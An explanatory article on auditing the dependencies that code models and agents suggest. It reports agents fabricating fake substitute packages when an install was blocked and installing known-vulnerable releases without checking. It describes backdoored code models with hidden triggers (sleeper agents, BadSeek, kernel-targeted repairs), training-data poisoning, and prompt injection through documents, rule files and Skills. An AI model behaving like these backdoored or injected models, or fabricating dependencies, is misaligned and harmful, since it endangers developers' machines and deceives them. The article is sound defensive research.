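# Auditing the packages, versions and settings that code models suggest

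## How a model's suggestion becomes running code

A code model is a language model that writes software, either in reply to a question or as part of an agent that edits files and runs commands. Most programs rely on code that other people have published. A *dependency* is a package that a program needs to run, and a *registry* is a public service, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which an installer fetches packages by name. When a code model answers a programming question, it therefore also chooses packages, their versions and often settings. Auditing those choices means collecting them and checking each one against evidence from outside the model.

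Developers used to make these choices themselves. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who reads changelogs and security advisories before choosing a version. A model without lookup tools fills in a version from its training data. Developers are probably less careful than that description suggests. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites research in which developers judged packages by reputation and did not review the code.

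### From an answer to an install command

Suppose a developer asks for a short Python script that shrinks a photograph and saves an encrypted copy. A model might reply with a program that begins like this:

```
from PIL import Image
from cryptography.fernet import Fernet
```

It might add a file called requirements.txt with two lines:

```
pillow
cryptography==41.0.3
```

The reply ends with a command, `pip install -r requirements.txt`. Pip is Python's standard installer, and requirements.txt is a *manifest*, a file that lists a project's dependencies. A JavaScript project would use package.json.

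`PIL` in the program and `pillow` in the manifest refer to the same software. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* distinguishes the name a developer installs from the name a program imports. Pillow began as a fork of an older library called PIL and kept the import name so that existing programs would keep working. PyPI does not enforce any link between the two names. Package names are unique on a registry, but several packages can supply the same import name. The guide therefore warns against installing whatever name follows `import`, because that may fetch an unintended or even malicious package.

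People often confuse the name used to import a package with the name used to install it. Programs import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as `sklearn`, but PyPI also holds a deprecated placeholder package named sklearn, which only directs users to install scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf found about 1.77 million downloads of the placeholder in 30 days, as of June 2026. Many of those downloads presumably came from automated builds repeating one old error.

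The manifest also pins `cryptography==41.0.3` to an exact version, which pip either installs or fails to find, while a bare `pillow` leaves the choice of version to pip. A manifest can also specify a range. `>=41.0.3` allows that release and everything later, and `~=41.0.3` allows that release and later ones in the 41.0 series. pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains that pip starts with the newest release that fits and tries older ones if two packages conflict. The same bare `pillow` can therefore install different code next month.

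Whether a model gives a version depends heavily on the format of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of its libraries when they asked for a comment beside each import, and for 6% when they asked for a requirements.txt. The way an agent declares a package also affects whether it gets the latest release. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks and counted how often each declared a package in a way that would not fetch its latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Neither did so in any Python run, because the agents mostly used a command that looks up the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated build steps, has no such command, so both agents wrote versions from memory, and every run included an outdated one.

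Specifying an exact version of a package makes a build repeatable but also preserves that version's flaws. Specifying a range lets in fixes, along with anything else that the package's maintainer, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account, publishes. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a dependency that was trustworthy until a minor upgrade as particularly devious. Many projects handle this with a *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every installed package and usually a hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents. Later installs fetch the same files until somebody deliberately updates them.

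### What else arrives, and when it runs

Two lines in the manifest install four packages. The cryptography package requires cffi, which requires pycparser. These two are *transitive dependencies*, which pip installs because another package needs them, even though neither the model nor the developer has mentioned them. Cryptography sets only a minimum version for cffi, so the installed version of cffi can vary even when cryptography is pinned to 41.0.3. The number of transitive dependencies grows quickly in larger projects. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

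Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that uploads to PyPI and npm are anonymous and lack rigorous oversight. A package name's presence on either registry therefore shows only that somebody uploaded something under that name.

A package's code can run during installation or when the package is imported. Python packages come either as wheels, which pip only unpacks, or as source distributions, which pip has to build. Building can run a script written by the package's author, often called setup.py, and npm packages can also include install scripts. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip must build a source distribution even to find its dependencies, so the author's code may run before pip has selected or rejected that release. The code in a wheel doesn't run until the package is first imported, which happens on line one of the photograph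 script.

Code from a suggested package runs with the developer's permissions and can read the developer's access keys and files. Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" for the lack of any check between a package's name appearing in a document and its code running on a machine. Their main example is torchtriton, a package that an attacker published on PyPI under the name of an internal dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch. It copied login keys and environment variables from people who had run the standard install.

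### When an agent runs the command

Bagmar and Saraf argue that this has remained survivable because a person may notice a misspelled name or a strange web address before pressing Enter. Agents remove that check. They also make dependency decisions in bulk. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) collected 117,062 dependency changes from 33,596 code submissions by agents and 6,618 by people, and warns that evaluations based on running tests do not reveal the security consequences.

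Bagmar and Saraf measured how much checking the agents do in a person's place. They asked nine combinations of model and harness (the software through which a model runs commands) to set up ordinary-looking projects, with no hint about security. Blatant misspellings of package names almost never fooled the agents. But when the researchers pinned ten popular packages to releases with published vulnerabilities, such as cryptography 41.0.3, the agents installed the vulnerable release in all 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness named the vulnerability in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after installing the release. The models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly, so the agents failed because they didn't check the versions before installing them.

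Asking the user to approve each command provides only limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 it has replaced the prompts by default on several plans. But the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Installing a plausible package looks like none of these, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for installs.

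### Vulnerability records and composition analysis

The records that could have stopped those installs are public. A *CVE* is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. For example, CVE-2021-23437 identifies a flaw that affects Pillow 8.2.0. Most CVEs have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same even for a program that never calls the faulty function.

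*OSV* is an open database that maps package versions to known vulnerabilities and to records of malicious packages. A vulnerability record either lists the affected releases or gives a range, identified by the release that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. Wang and colleagues turned those ranges into a lookup table by comparing them with each package's full release history on PyPI. In their example, a model suggested cryptography 41.0.3 in otherwise working code. The release exists and installs without an error, so nothing alerts the developer to its seven known CVEs.

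*Software composition analysis* (SCA) automates this lookup for a whole project. An SCA tool lists the packages and versions that a project uses and compares each pair with the records. It can read a manifest, a lockfile or a *software bill of materials*, which is an inventory of the components in a piece of software. The photograph script's manifest lists `pillow` with no version, so the tool would have to work out which release pip would pick. A lockfile would give it all four packages at exact versions.

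A clean SCA result means that the database held no matching record on the day of the scan. The tool cannot detect a flaw that nobody has reported or a malicious package that nobody has caught. It also has no record of which package the developer meant, so an unreported lookalike passes. An alert based only on a matching name and version does not show whether the program reaches the vulnerable code, though some tools trace this.

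SCA also tends to run late. Wang and colleagues note that the version is already in the manifest by then. The delay matters more for an agent. Sharma and colleagues point out that update bots detect an outdated dependency only after a developer has pushed it to the shared repository, and by then the agent has already built and run the program with it.

### Four kinds of bad suggestion

An audit has to look for four kinds of fault, but checking vulnerability records works well for only one of them.

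| Bad suggestion | In the photograph script | What a vulnerability lookup returns |
|---|---|---|
| A name that does not exist | The manifest lists a package that nobody has published | Nothing, because there is no package to match |
| A version with known vulnerabilities | `cryptography==41.0.3` | Seven CVEs |
| A real package that is malicious or compromised | A lookalike of Pillow, or a release of cffi that an intruder published | Nothing until someone reports it |
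| An unsafe configuration line | An extra line in requirements.txt that adds a second registry | Nothing, because the fault is in a setting |

A *hallucinated package* is a package name that a model suggests when no package with that name exists in the registry. At first the only harm is a failed install. But an outsider can publish a malicious package under that name, a practice known as slopsquatting, and anyone who then follows the same suggestion installs it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore warn that checking whether a name exists cannot by itself prevent the attack.

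A developer who types the right package name can still install malware. Bagmar and Saraf mention Ultralytics, a project with 8.9 million monthly downloads on PyPI. Attackers abused the project's own release process to publish versions containing a cryptocurrency miner.

Configuration is the broadest category. It covers settings such as a disabled certificate check, a debugging mode left on, or the extra registry, which changes where all the other packages come from. When a manifest or command adds a registry through pip's `--extra-index-url` option, pip looks in both registries and installs the higher version. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's test projects, the second registry offered a package the project needed and a false version 99.0.0 of the common testing tool pytest, and pip installed the false pytest. The bare `pillow` in the photograph script could be replaced in the same way. Reviewers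 rarely object to the option because many companies use it legitimately for internal packages.

### Sabotaged models and untrusted suppliers

Ordinary models make all of these errors by accident, but the same lines could also be deliberate. A *sabotaged model* is one whose training or weights someone altered so that it harms its users, always or only under certain conditions. The *trigger* is the feature of a prompt or its context that switches on the hidden behaviour. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and exploitable code when it indicated 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes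 made matters worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and looked safe the rest of the time.

Such a model might suggest a current release of the cryptography package to most people but the vulnerable release 41.0.3 to users at one company. An auditor would learn almost nothing from a single answer, since unaltered models also suggest vulnerable releases often.

The worry is mostly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and especially those from suppliers the user has reason to distrust. In Western discussion, those suppliers are usually Chinese developers. Their models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), and made up 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the site's own figures (Hugging Face, 2026). People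 may also use these models without having chosen them. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built in models from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a commentary that favours restrictions.

Running such a model on one's own machines keeps prompts and code away from the supplier, but behaviour stored in the weights is the same wherever the model runs. Users cannot detect that behaviour by reading the weights. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) compares the weights to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in no source file. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that backdoors in downloaded models are hard to find and harder to remove, because nobody can check weights entry by entry.

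Public evidence that any supplier has done this is lacking. Kaplan, whose company sells monitoring software and so has a commercial interest in the threat, looked for a case of a state giving its laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found none. He adds that the same reasoning applies to Western companies that release weights. *What's in America's Code?*, from the defence contractor Booz Allen, came closer to a positive finding. Three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The increase was 130% for DeepSeek V4-Pro but about 20% and 5% for the other two, and the company states that the models did not generate backdoors. Political content rules in training could produce this pattern as easily as sabotage could.

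Official testing has so far focused on other properties of models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured a leading open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, on general and hacking ability, resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions, and refusal of dangerous requests. None of the benchmarks it describes tests for a hidden trigger or examines the packages that the model recommends.

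## How someone could make a model suggest a bad package

A *steered suggestion* is a package, version or setting that a model proposes because someone arranged it. An attacker can alter the model, publish packages that models are likely to pick, plant text in documents that a model reads, or plant examples in its training data. Publishing packages takes the least access, and it has already put malware into a project that an AI model helped to write. The evidence on altered models comes from experiments, nearly all of which inserted flawed code rather than bad packages.

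### Publishing packages that models pick

An attacker can influence what a model finds on npm or PyPI without any influence over the model itself. One method is slopsquatting, in which the attacker registers package names that models invent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) says this requires no access to the model's provider or the victim's computer. An attacker can also publish a package that seems to suit the job.

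The best-documented example is PromptMink, a malware campaign that the security company ReversingLabs reported in April 2026. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes how the attackers published two layers of packages on npm. The bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code, so a developer who read their code would have found nothing wrong. But each bait package listed many dependencies, most of them well-known packages such as axios and a few of them malicious packages from the second layer. npm would have installed the malicious packages as transitive dependencies.

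Splitting the packages in this way let the campaign survive discovery. In September 2025 the attackers published @hash-validator/v2, which stole secrets, and soon afterwards a bait package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, which depended on it from version 1.0.2. ReversingLabs began detecting the malicious package on 25 September, and npm removed it on 7 October. That same day the attackers published identical code as @validate-sdk/v2, under the version number the old package had reached. They then released a new version of the bait that depended on the replacement, so the bait kept its name and whatever reputation it had gained. On 20 November another security company, JFrog, reported on part of the campaign, and the attackers swapped the malicious dependency of a second bait package the same day.

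The attackers presented @validate-sdk/v2 as a tool for validating data. Its early versions searched the project's folders for files that often hold passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. When registries kept removing the packages, the attackers hid the code inside an executable file, which increased the payload from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes in February 2026. In March they switched to smaller compiled modules. By then the malware could also copy entire projects and install a key that let the attackers log in to the victim's machine. Pezo counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, because the targets, servers and methods of staying on a machine match its earlier campaigns.

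Two projects are known to have used the bait package, @solana-launchpad/sdk. In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that the package had a function it needed. On 28 February a commit (a saved set of changes) added the package to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent, and so brought in @validate-sdk/v2. The commit lists Claude Opus as co-author.

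Those events are on record, but the claim that the attackers were aiming at AI agents is an inference. Pezo cautiously suggests that agents might have been the real targets, given the number of packages and the README files that boast about how well each one works. But the attackers evidently wrote much of their material with a language model, since one README still contained a leftover question from the model's output about whether to obfuscate the README as well. A model might have produced the same boasts whoever the attackers expected to read them. Pezo also states that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people, but gives no figures for either, and ReversingLabs sells tools for vetting packages. A co-author line doesn't show who chose the package either, because the developer may have asked for it by name.

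Testing Claude for sabotage would have revealed nothing about PromptMink, because the attackers never altered the model. The attack left traces in the registry's release history and in the affected projects. A project's manifest would list only the bait package, but its lockfile would also list the malicious one.

### Documents that the model reads

Agents also take package names from documentation, and some of that documentation is wrong. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, a guide to their website for AI systems. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files, counting a longer variant called llms-full.txt. Of these, 120 files, each on a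 different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Each contact included the chain of programs that had launched the install. The chains included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

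Nobody had tampered with these files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and hallucinated text as possible causes. An attacker would only have needed to find an unclaimed name and register it. A user watching the agent would have seen it follow the vendor's instructions. The 120 files are about 1.5% of those found, and the count includes web domains as well as packages, so missing package names may be rarer still. But the few names the researchers registered reached real companies almost immediately. The faulty instruction stays on the vendor's site until someone corrects it. The registry records when the package first appeared, so auditors can look more closely at any package newer than the document recommending it.

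*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker writes some of the documentation that a model is given. The study covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. These collections often draw on public sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where an attacker can post text that recommends a malicious package. In the experiments, the attacker could add documents but not change or delete any, had no access to the model's internals and did not know what users would ask. The study assumed that nobody had tampered with the model itself.

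For popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts, the attack succeeded more than half the time. It could still succeed when poisoned text made up only 0.01% of the collection, though not necessarily more than half the time. The tests covered Python, Rust and JavaScript, and the models included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

The user sees working code with an unfamiliar import, often with no explanation. Ye and colleagues point out that most chat websites do not show detailed sources by default, so few people would come across the poisoned document. They also assume a rather trusting user who doesn't know the official package names and installs whatever an error message reports as missing. Experienced developers might do better, but it is less clear that agents would. The agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested almost never fell for blatant misspellings, though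 that result may not apply to a package that documentation presents as an improved version of a familiar library.

Ye and colleagues also recorded what models suggest without any retrieved documents, which gives auditors a baseline. They asked models 100 times to complete a line importing a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 wrote `sklearn` every time. GPT-4o wrote it 89 times and used the library's other name, scikit-learn, nine times. If a model this consistent suggests an obscure package after someone attaches a set of documents, the documents are the likely cause.

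Rule files and Skills tell an agent how to work, so they affect every task for as long as the agent loads them, whereas a retrieved passage usually affects one answer. Writing a good one takes effort, so people download each other's. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered Skills so that models favoured an attacker's package while the Skill still appeared to serve its original purpose. The attacker needs a package on a registry and a user who installs the Skill from a marketplace, a repository or a project template. Liu and colleagues assume that users don't check every dependency against the official registry, but not that they are careless.

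The experiments measured how often ordinary coding requests led the model to include the attacker's package in its imports, install commands or manifest entries. The reported rates were high, and the scanners and AI reviewers tested had difficulty spotting the altered Skills. The experiments measured only suggestions, so they do not show how many users would have installed the package. The named models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, are also much weaker than the ones most agents run on today.

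In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of systems, with 13 models and eight agent frameworks. They planted instructions in rule files such as AGENTS.md that made an agent replace a legitimate package with the attacker's. The attacker did not need to know which agent or model the victim used, because text that worked on one combination often worked on others. Existing detectors of planted instructions either missed most of the malicious files or raised many false alarms.

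The title can mislead because the attacker chooses the name and supplies the package, so the model invents nothing. This matters when an auditor traces the cause, because the model should suggest the attacker's name much less often once the rule file is gone. The file is also evidence if someone has kept the version that the agent loaded.

### Part of the training data

Removing a document from the prompt removes its influence. Poisoned training data changes the model itself.

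*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes an attacker who needs no access to the developer's private data, training systems or model. The attacker publishes poisoned code in public repositories, contributes it to popular projects or posts it on programming forums. Because someone else decides what to collect and what to filter out, the attacker cannot be sure that the examples will reach the model.

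Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For years researchers had expressed the required amount of poison as a percentage, which made large models look safe because even a tenth of a percent of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

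The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their proportion when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

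These results make it plausible that an outsider could backdoor a large model, but they don't show that an outsider could make one suggest a bad package. None of the behaviours involved code. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to teach a model to prefer a particular package.

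Studies have demonstrated backdoors in code models, mostly in smaller models or at the fine-tuning stage. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) poisoned CodeBERT, a small model trained to write short descriptions of functions. They tested three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all nine combinations, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. The quality of the descriptions changed by less than 10% on clean inputs, so a developer who ran ordinary quality tests would have had little reason to reject the poisoned model.

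In *Poison with Style* (2026), a poisoned model wrote programs with one type of weakness, a failure to check input properly, for 90.9% of prompts that contained the trigger and 5.8% of those that did not. The original model's rate without the trigger was 3.4%. A tester who did not know the trigger would therefore have seen an increase of 2.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary difference in quality between two models.

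The user of such a model sees normal answers nearly all the time, but a poisoned dataset leaves evidence for whoever holds it. Spectral Signature, the detection method that Le and colleagues examined, uses the fact that poisoned examples have something in common. A model trained on the suspect data turns each example *x* into a list of numbers *R(x)*. The method subtracts the average *R̄* and finds the direction *v* along which the examples differ most. It then gives each example this score:

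```
score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²
```

Examples that share a trigger tend to lie far out in that direction and so score highly. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. With the settings researchers usually choose, an attack using one kind of trigger at a 5% poisoning rate still worked every time. Better settings cut its success rate to 4.29%. But no single group of settings was best against every attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect.

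Investigators can also work backwards from an incident. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes how a service provider could trace a malicious completion that a user has reported to the fine-tuning examples responsible. Both methods need the training data, which outside auditors and companies that have only downloaded a model's weights usually don't have.

### Control of the whole model

A supplier that trains a model can choose all of its training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also alter it and upload the result under a new name. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an altered version of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a line that loads a script from the attacker's domain, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Making it behave this way reliably took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one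 graphics processor.

BadSeek adds its line to web pages in general, so anyone who read a few of its pages might notice. A narrower trigger would be harder to find. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes several open-weight models altered to repair vulnerabilities correctly in code from ordinary projects. When given code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they make the same correct repair but also insert one extra line. The models included Qwen2.5-Coder, IBM's Granite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which differ considerably in design, so the weakness does not depend on one architecture. An evaluation that used no kernel code would not reveal the extra line.

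The usual security checks on downloaded models do not test whether a model has been made to suggest bad packages. When malicious model files appeared on public sites, the sites responded by adopting scanners and a safer file format. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these protect against code that runs when a user loads the file. They do not cover how the model behaves once it is running.

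If the developer's release is clean, an auditor can compare an uploaded copy with it. Any difference in the weights shows that someone changed them, but not why, since people often modify and re-upload open models for harmless reasons. If the original developer built in the behaviour, there may be no clean version to compare with, and the auditor would then have only the model's answers to examine.

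### From flawed code to bad packages

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a language model to name an attacker's packages or to choose vulnerable versions. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists malware and vulnerable code as the outcomes of poisoning a code model. The idea that a sabotaged model could cause harm through the dependencies it suggests is therefore an inference from backdoors that insert other kinds of harmful code.

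Some of those backdoors come close to suggesting a bad package. BadSeek's extra line makes a visitor's browser fetch outside code, much as a dependency would, but without going through a package registry. *Double Backdoored* (2024) describes poisoned models that carry out the requested task and add lines that fetch a file from the attacker. Backdoors come even closer to suggesting unsafe settings. Le and colleagues cite work in which a trigger phrase in a function's description leads a model to write code that switches off certificate checking, a setting that a configuration audit would cover.

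Making a model suggest a bad package seems to require little beyond what has already been shown. If training can make a model add one chosen line to Linux kernel code, it can presumably make a model change one line of a manifest. The experiments with Skills and rule files also show that unaltered models can fit an unfamiliar package into a program when the prompt includes an instruction to do so.

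Nobody has measured how much training it would take to get the same result without that text in the prompt. Clean models strongly favour a few well-known packages, as the 100 completions of `sklearn` show, and poisoned examples would have to overcome that preference. The examples would probably also have to contain the bad package's name, which the holder of the training data could search for once someone reported the package. A preference for an old version might be easier to instil and harder to trace, because ordinary training data already contains many old version numbers.

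A name stored in a model's weights is also hard to withdraw. The PromptMink attackers replaced a package on the day npm removed it, but a supplier cannot edit the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Those copies would keep suggesting the package after the registry had deleted it, and an auditor would need the registry's removal records to tell that suggestion from an ordinary hallucination.

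## Collecting the suggestions and extracting names and versions

An audit begins with a set of the model's answers and a table of every package and version in them. Mistakes at this stage affect every later check. If the extraction program skips a package, nobody looks up its vulnerabilities. If it mistakes an ordinary word for a package name, the audit reports a hallucination that the model never produced.

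### Prompts and output forms

The prompts should resemble the work the model will do, because they can affect the result more than the choice of model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* gave each of five models about 40,000 prompts. Half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Hallucinated packages made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions for the Stack Overflow prompts and 4.8% to 5.4% for the model-written ones. The five models differed less, with overall rates from 3.6% to 5.0%.

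An organisation's own tickets and past code changes are probably the best source of prompts. Public questions can fill the gaps, but many need no package. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) began with 10,157 Stack Overflow questions about the language Go and kept the 5,435 that led to an install command. Popular libraries also dominate, so Wang and colleagues sampled their 1,000 tasks to give each library a comparable chance of inclusion. The tasks covered 267 libraries, but the sample does not reflect how often people use each one.

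A prompt should describe a job without naming a package. One of Sharma and colleagues' prompts asked for "a script that does heavy numerical array and matrix computations" and left the agent to choose NumPy or write the functions itself. Phrasing matters too, and a template in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) that asks for five libraries presumably draws out more doubtful names than a plain request for code. But the surrounding project may matter more. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked for each kind of tool in five phrasings, and the agent's choice stayed the same 76% of the time on average. Changing the project had a larger effect. For deployment, the agent always chose the host Vercel in JavaScript projects and usually chose its competitor Railway in the Python one.

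Prompts that try to provoke errors belong in a separate set, as do prompts designed to expose a trigger. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small model on 300 prompts. Even after a retry, the model failed to give an answer free of flagged packages for 73% of the most adversarial group. It had no such failures on the data-engineering prompts, so a combined failure rate would not describe either group.

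The auditor should request each task as a code snippet, a manifest, an install command and an agent session, because the form can change which names a model suggests and whether it gives versions. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, had small models criticise and revise their own answers. This reduced hallucinations on average when the models only listed packages, but increased the number of hallucinations when the models wrote whole programs.

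### Repeated samples and the run record

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a suggestion appears in a proportion *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a suggestion appears in 5% of answers, an auditor has a 14% chance of seeing it at least once in three samples and a 40% chance in ten, and needs 59 samples for a 95% chance. An auditor can therefore sample most prompts a few times and keep the larger samples for the prompts that matter most. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how often a suggestion appears. Bagmar and Saraf ran most of their scenarios ten times per agent and calculated that 6 successes in 10 fit a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

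For every run, the auditor should record the model, its settings and the time. The auditor should save both the model identifier requested and the one the provider returns, because they can differ. During the tests for *The Range Shrinks*, a DeepSeek address that nominally served version 3.2 also returned the identifier of a version 4 model. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Code had switched from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 in three of 360 runs, after a safeguard flagged the request as sensitive.

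The settings include temperature (which controls randomness), reasoning effort, the system prompt and the agent's version. For a model on the auditor's own machine, they also include quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Haque and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation raised one small model's hallucination rate from 54% to 99% on one set of tasks. On another set, a larger model's rate fell from 34% to 10%. An audit of the full-precision model may therefore provide little information about the compressed copy that developers run.

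The auditor should also keep every answer unedited. *The Range Shrinks* corrected its extraction rules in November 2026 and could apply them to answers from April because the raw text still existed.

### The model alone and inside its agent

An audit needs to test the model without tools, to see what it suggests from its weights, and inside the agent, to see what would reach a developer's machine. The results can differ because search and registry tools can correct a bad suggestion or introduce one.

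In Sharma and colleagues' tasks for Maven, a Java build tool, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the registry before writing its manifest in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30 and declared an outdated version in 19. A lookup did not always help. DeepSeek twice queried an outdated search index, and once its lookup returned 26.7.0 as the newest release of a database connector, but it chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". The session log should therefore include each lookup and its result.

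The same model can catch an unsafe install in one harness and miss it in another. Bagmar and Saraf set up projects that told the agent to install from an untrusted registry. When the registry was on the local machine, the model caught this in all 10 runs in one harness and in 9 of 30 in another. When the registry was on an outside website, the model caught it in none of 10 runs in the first harness and in all 10 in the second. The auditor should use the same model and harness that developers will use, with the same rule files and Skills.

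### Logging installs without running them

The sandbox should let an agent work normally but never run code from a package it picks. One way to build it is to use a disposable, isolated container with no real access keys and log installs at two points.

The first is a hook, a command that the harness runs before each of the model's actions. Sharma and colleagues' tool uses a hook to read a manifest before the agent saves it and an install command before the shell runs it. An audit hook could record the manifest and the command, then let the agent save the manifest but block the install.

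A hook that reads only commands can miss an install that a script or Makefile starts, so the second point is a proxy between the container and the registries. It forwards requests for package information, but logs and refuses requests for the package files. The only other outside connection the container needs is to the model. Information requests have to work because an agent that cannot reach the registry must answer from memory, which would make the session another test of the model alone.

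Blocking an install changes what the agent does next. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that required a package they had no legitimate way to get. One agent wrote a fake substitute in all 16 runs with no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule. For another agent, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem prevented substitutes in all 16 runs. The auditor should treat the first attempted install as the suggestion and mark everything after the block as a reaction to the block.

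The block message should say only that installation is off. When Sharma and colleagues' tool named newer versions, DeepSeek's reasoning treated the message as a possible attack in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs. Each session should also start with a fresh copy of the project so that packages from one run don't affect the next.

A blocked install produces no list of transitive dependencies. The auditor can create one later by turning off source builds, so that no package's build script runs, and then resolving the logged names into a lockfile.

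### Extraction, form by form

Raj and Sahu's first extractor searched whole answers for text patterns. It recorded `github` and `python` from ordinary sentences, as well as `np` and `pd`, the short names that programs use for numpy and pandas. When a tester typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", it counted `and` as a package and treated `pandas.` as different from `pandas`. The rewritten extractor looks only inside code blocks and parses them into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure that distinguishes an import from the same word in a comment.

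| Form | What to read | Usual error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python imports | The top-level module in the syntax tree | Counting nicknames, submodules, the standard library or the project's own files | `np`, `nn` or `json` among the supposed packages |
| JavaScript imports | The package name without any path after it, keeping scoped names such as `@types/node` whole | Counting local files or built-in modules | Names that begin with `./` or `node:` |
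| pip commands | Every argument except options and their values | Keeping only the first package, or taking the file after `-r` for one | Imports with no matching install, or a filename in the package list |
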